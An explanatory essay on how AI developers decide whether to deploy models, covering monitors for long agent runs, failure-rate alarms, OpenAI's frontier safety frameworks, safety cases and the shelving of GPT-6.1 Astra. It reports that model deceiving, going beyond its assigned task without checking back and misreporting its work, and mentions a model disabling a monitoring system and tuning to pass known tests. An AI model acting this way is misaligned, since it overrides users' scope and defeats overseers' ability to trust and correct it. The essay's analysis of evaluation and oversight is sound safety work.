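OpenAI's monitor for long runs is a recent counterpart for language-model agents. When a run appears to be getting around a restriction, the monitor pauses it and alerts the user, who decides whether to continue it.

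The refund shop could use a simpler alarm. If it audits 500 routine requests a week, it should find about five failures, and 11 or more would be a reason to reassess. This alarm would go off by chance about twice in three years, but if the failure rate doubled to 2%, it would have a 42% chance of going off each week. Comparing forecasts with real rates after release, as Williams and colleagues did for ChatGPT, serves the same purpose. A reassessment may also end in a narrower deployment, as when California barred Waymo from its freeways.

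### What companies require before release

The published rules for the most capable models rely largely on thresholds described in words. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a model that reaches a "High" level of dangerous capability can't be deployed until the company has "sufficiently minimized" the associated risks. An internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, company leaders accept or reject its advice, and a committee of the board oversees them. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* explains that a model reaches the "Critical" level for cybersecurity if, with the right tools, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step.

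These thresholds concern what a model *can* do. To assess how often it misbehaves, OpenAI added a separate test before staff may use a model, which its *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* calls a blocking alignment evaluation. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* explains how the company's practices fit Californian and European law, but the Preparedness Framework remains the basis for its decisions.

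*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a *safety case* as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. For the refund agent, the safety case might claim that failures cost the shop less than 50 cents per routine request. The trials would provide evidence for the failure rate, and planted errors would provide evidence for the share of errors that staff miss. The shop would still have to argue that next year's requests will resemble those in the trials, and someone would have to decide that 50 cents is acceptable.

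*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) recommended that governments encourage companies to produce safety cases. Two years later, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* still described them as an aspiration, and acknowledged that they are hard to make as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power because each new level of capability brings unprecedented complexity.

### The GPT-6.1 Astra decision

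On 28 September 2026, the day it published those guidelines, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, a model planned for October. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that the company found high levels of deception and a willingness to go beyond the assigned task without checking back. According to *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* (Kanchwala, 2026), OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, told the *Wall Street Journal* that the model did worse than its predecessor on two safety evaluations, falling short in staying within its authorised scope and in reporting its work to users.

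The newspaper did not identify the evaluations, and Kanchwala's account contains no scores, passing mark or number of trials. Without these figures, outsiders can't tell how far the model fell short.

A rule against releasing any model that is worse than its predecessor is also incomplete. The company must decide how large a decline matters, because a new model exactly as safe as the old one would still score worse on about half its evaluations by chance. And a model that improves on a dangerous predecessor may still be too dangerous to release.

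The decision does show that a qualitative standard can stop a launch, even one only weeks away.

### Numerical limits

A numerical limit set in advance is harder to relax quietly when a launch date approaches. To set one, a company must also state what counts as a failure, which mix of contexts the limit covers, and how many trials it requires. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* allows the company to adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. The company promises to first confirm that the risks have changed, and to acknowledge the adjustment publicly. But if the original requirement is that risks be "sufficiently minimized", the public would have trouble judging how far the company had lowered its standard.

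One objection is that rare failures are too hard to measure. GPT-6 Astra had 34 serious flags in OpenAI's simulated coding tasks, and a successor flagged 50% more often would have about 51. The difference of 17 is less than two standard errors, so the decline could easily go undetected even in a test with more than 54,000 tasks.

A precise count may also measure the wrong thing. The LessWrong post *GPT-6 Astra the system card alignment and what comes next* strongly objects to drawing conclusions about alignment from flag rates on everyday tasks. A model could behave well on those and badly when the stakes are high. Developers may tune a model until it passes a known test without making it safer elsewhere. A fixed list of limits can't cover a failure that nobody has thought to measure. OpenAI paused its long-running model because of what staff saw it do, without waiting for a rate to exceed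 a limit.

These objections are much stronger against using a number to approve a system than against using one to reject it. If the refund agent fails on 12% of disputes in a fair test, the owner has enough reason not to let it handle them. A low failure rate is enough to approve it for routine requests only because those failures are common enough to count and the shop knows roughly what each costs. A company whose AI model might disable a monitoring system once in several thousand runs has far fewer failures to count and no agreed estimate of the harm each would do. It can still set a failure rate above which it will not release the model, but if the rate is below that limit, the company has to judge whether to release it.
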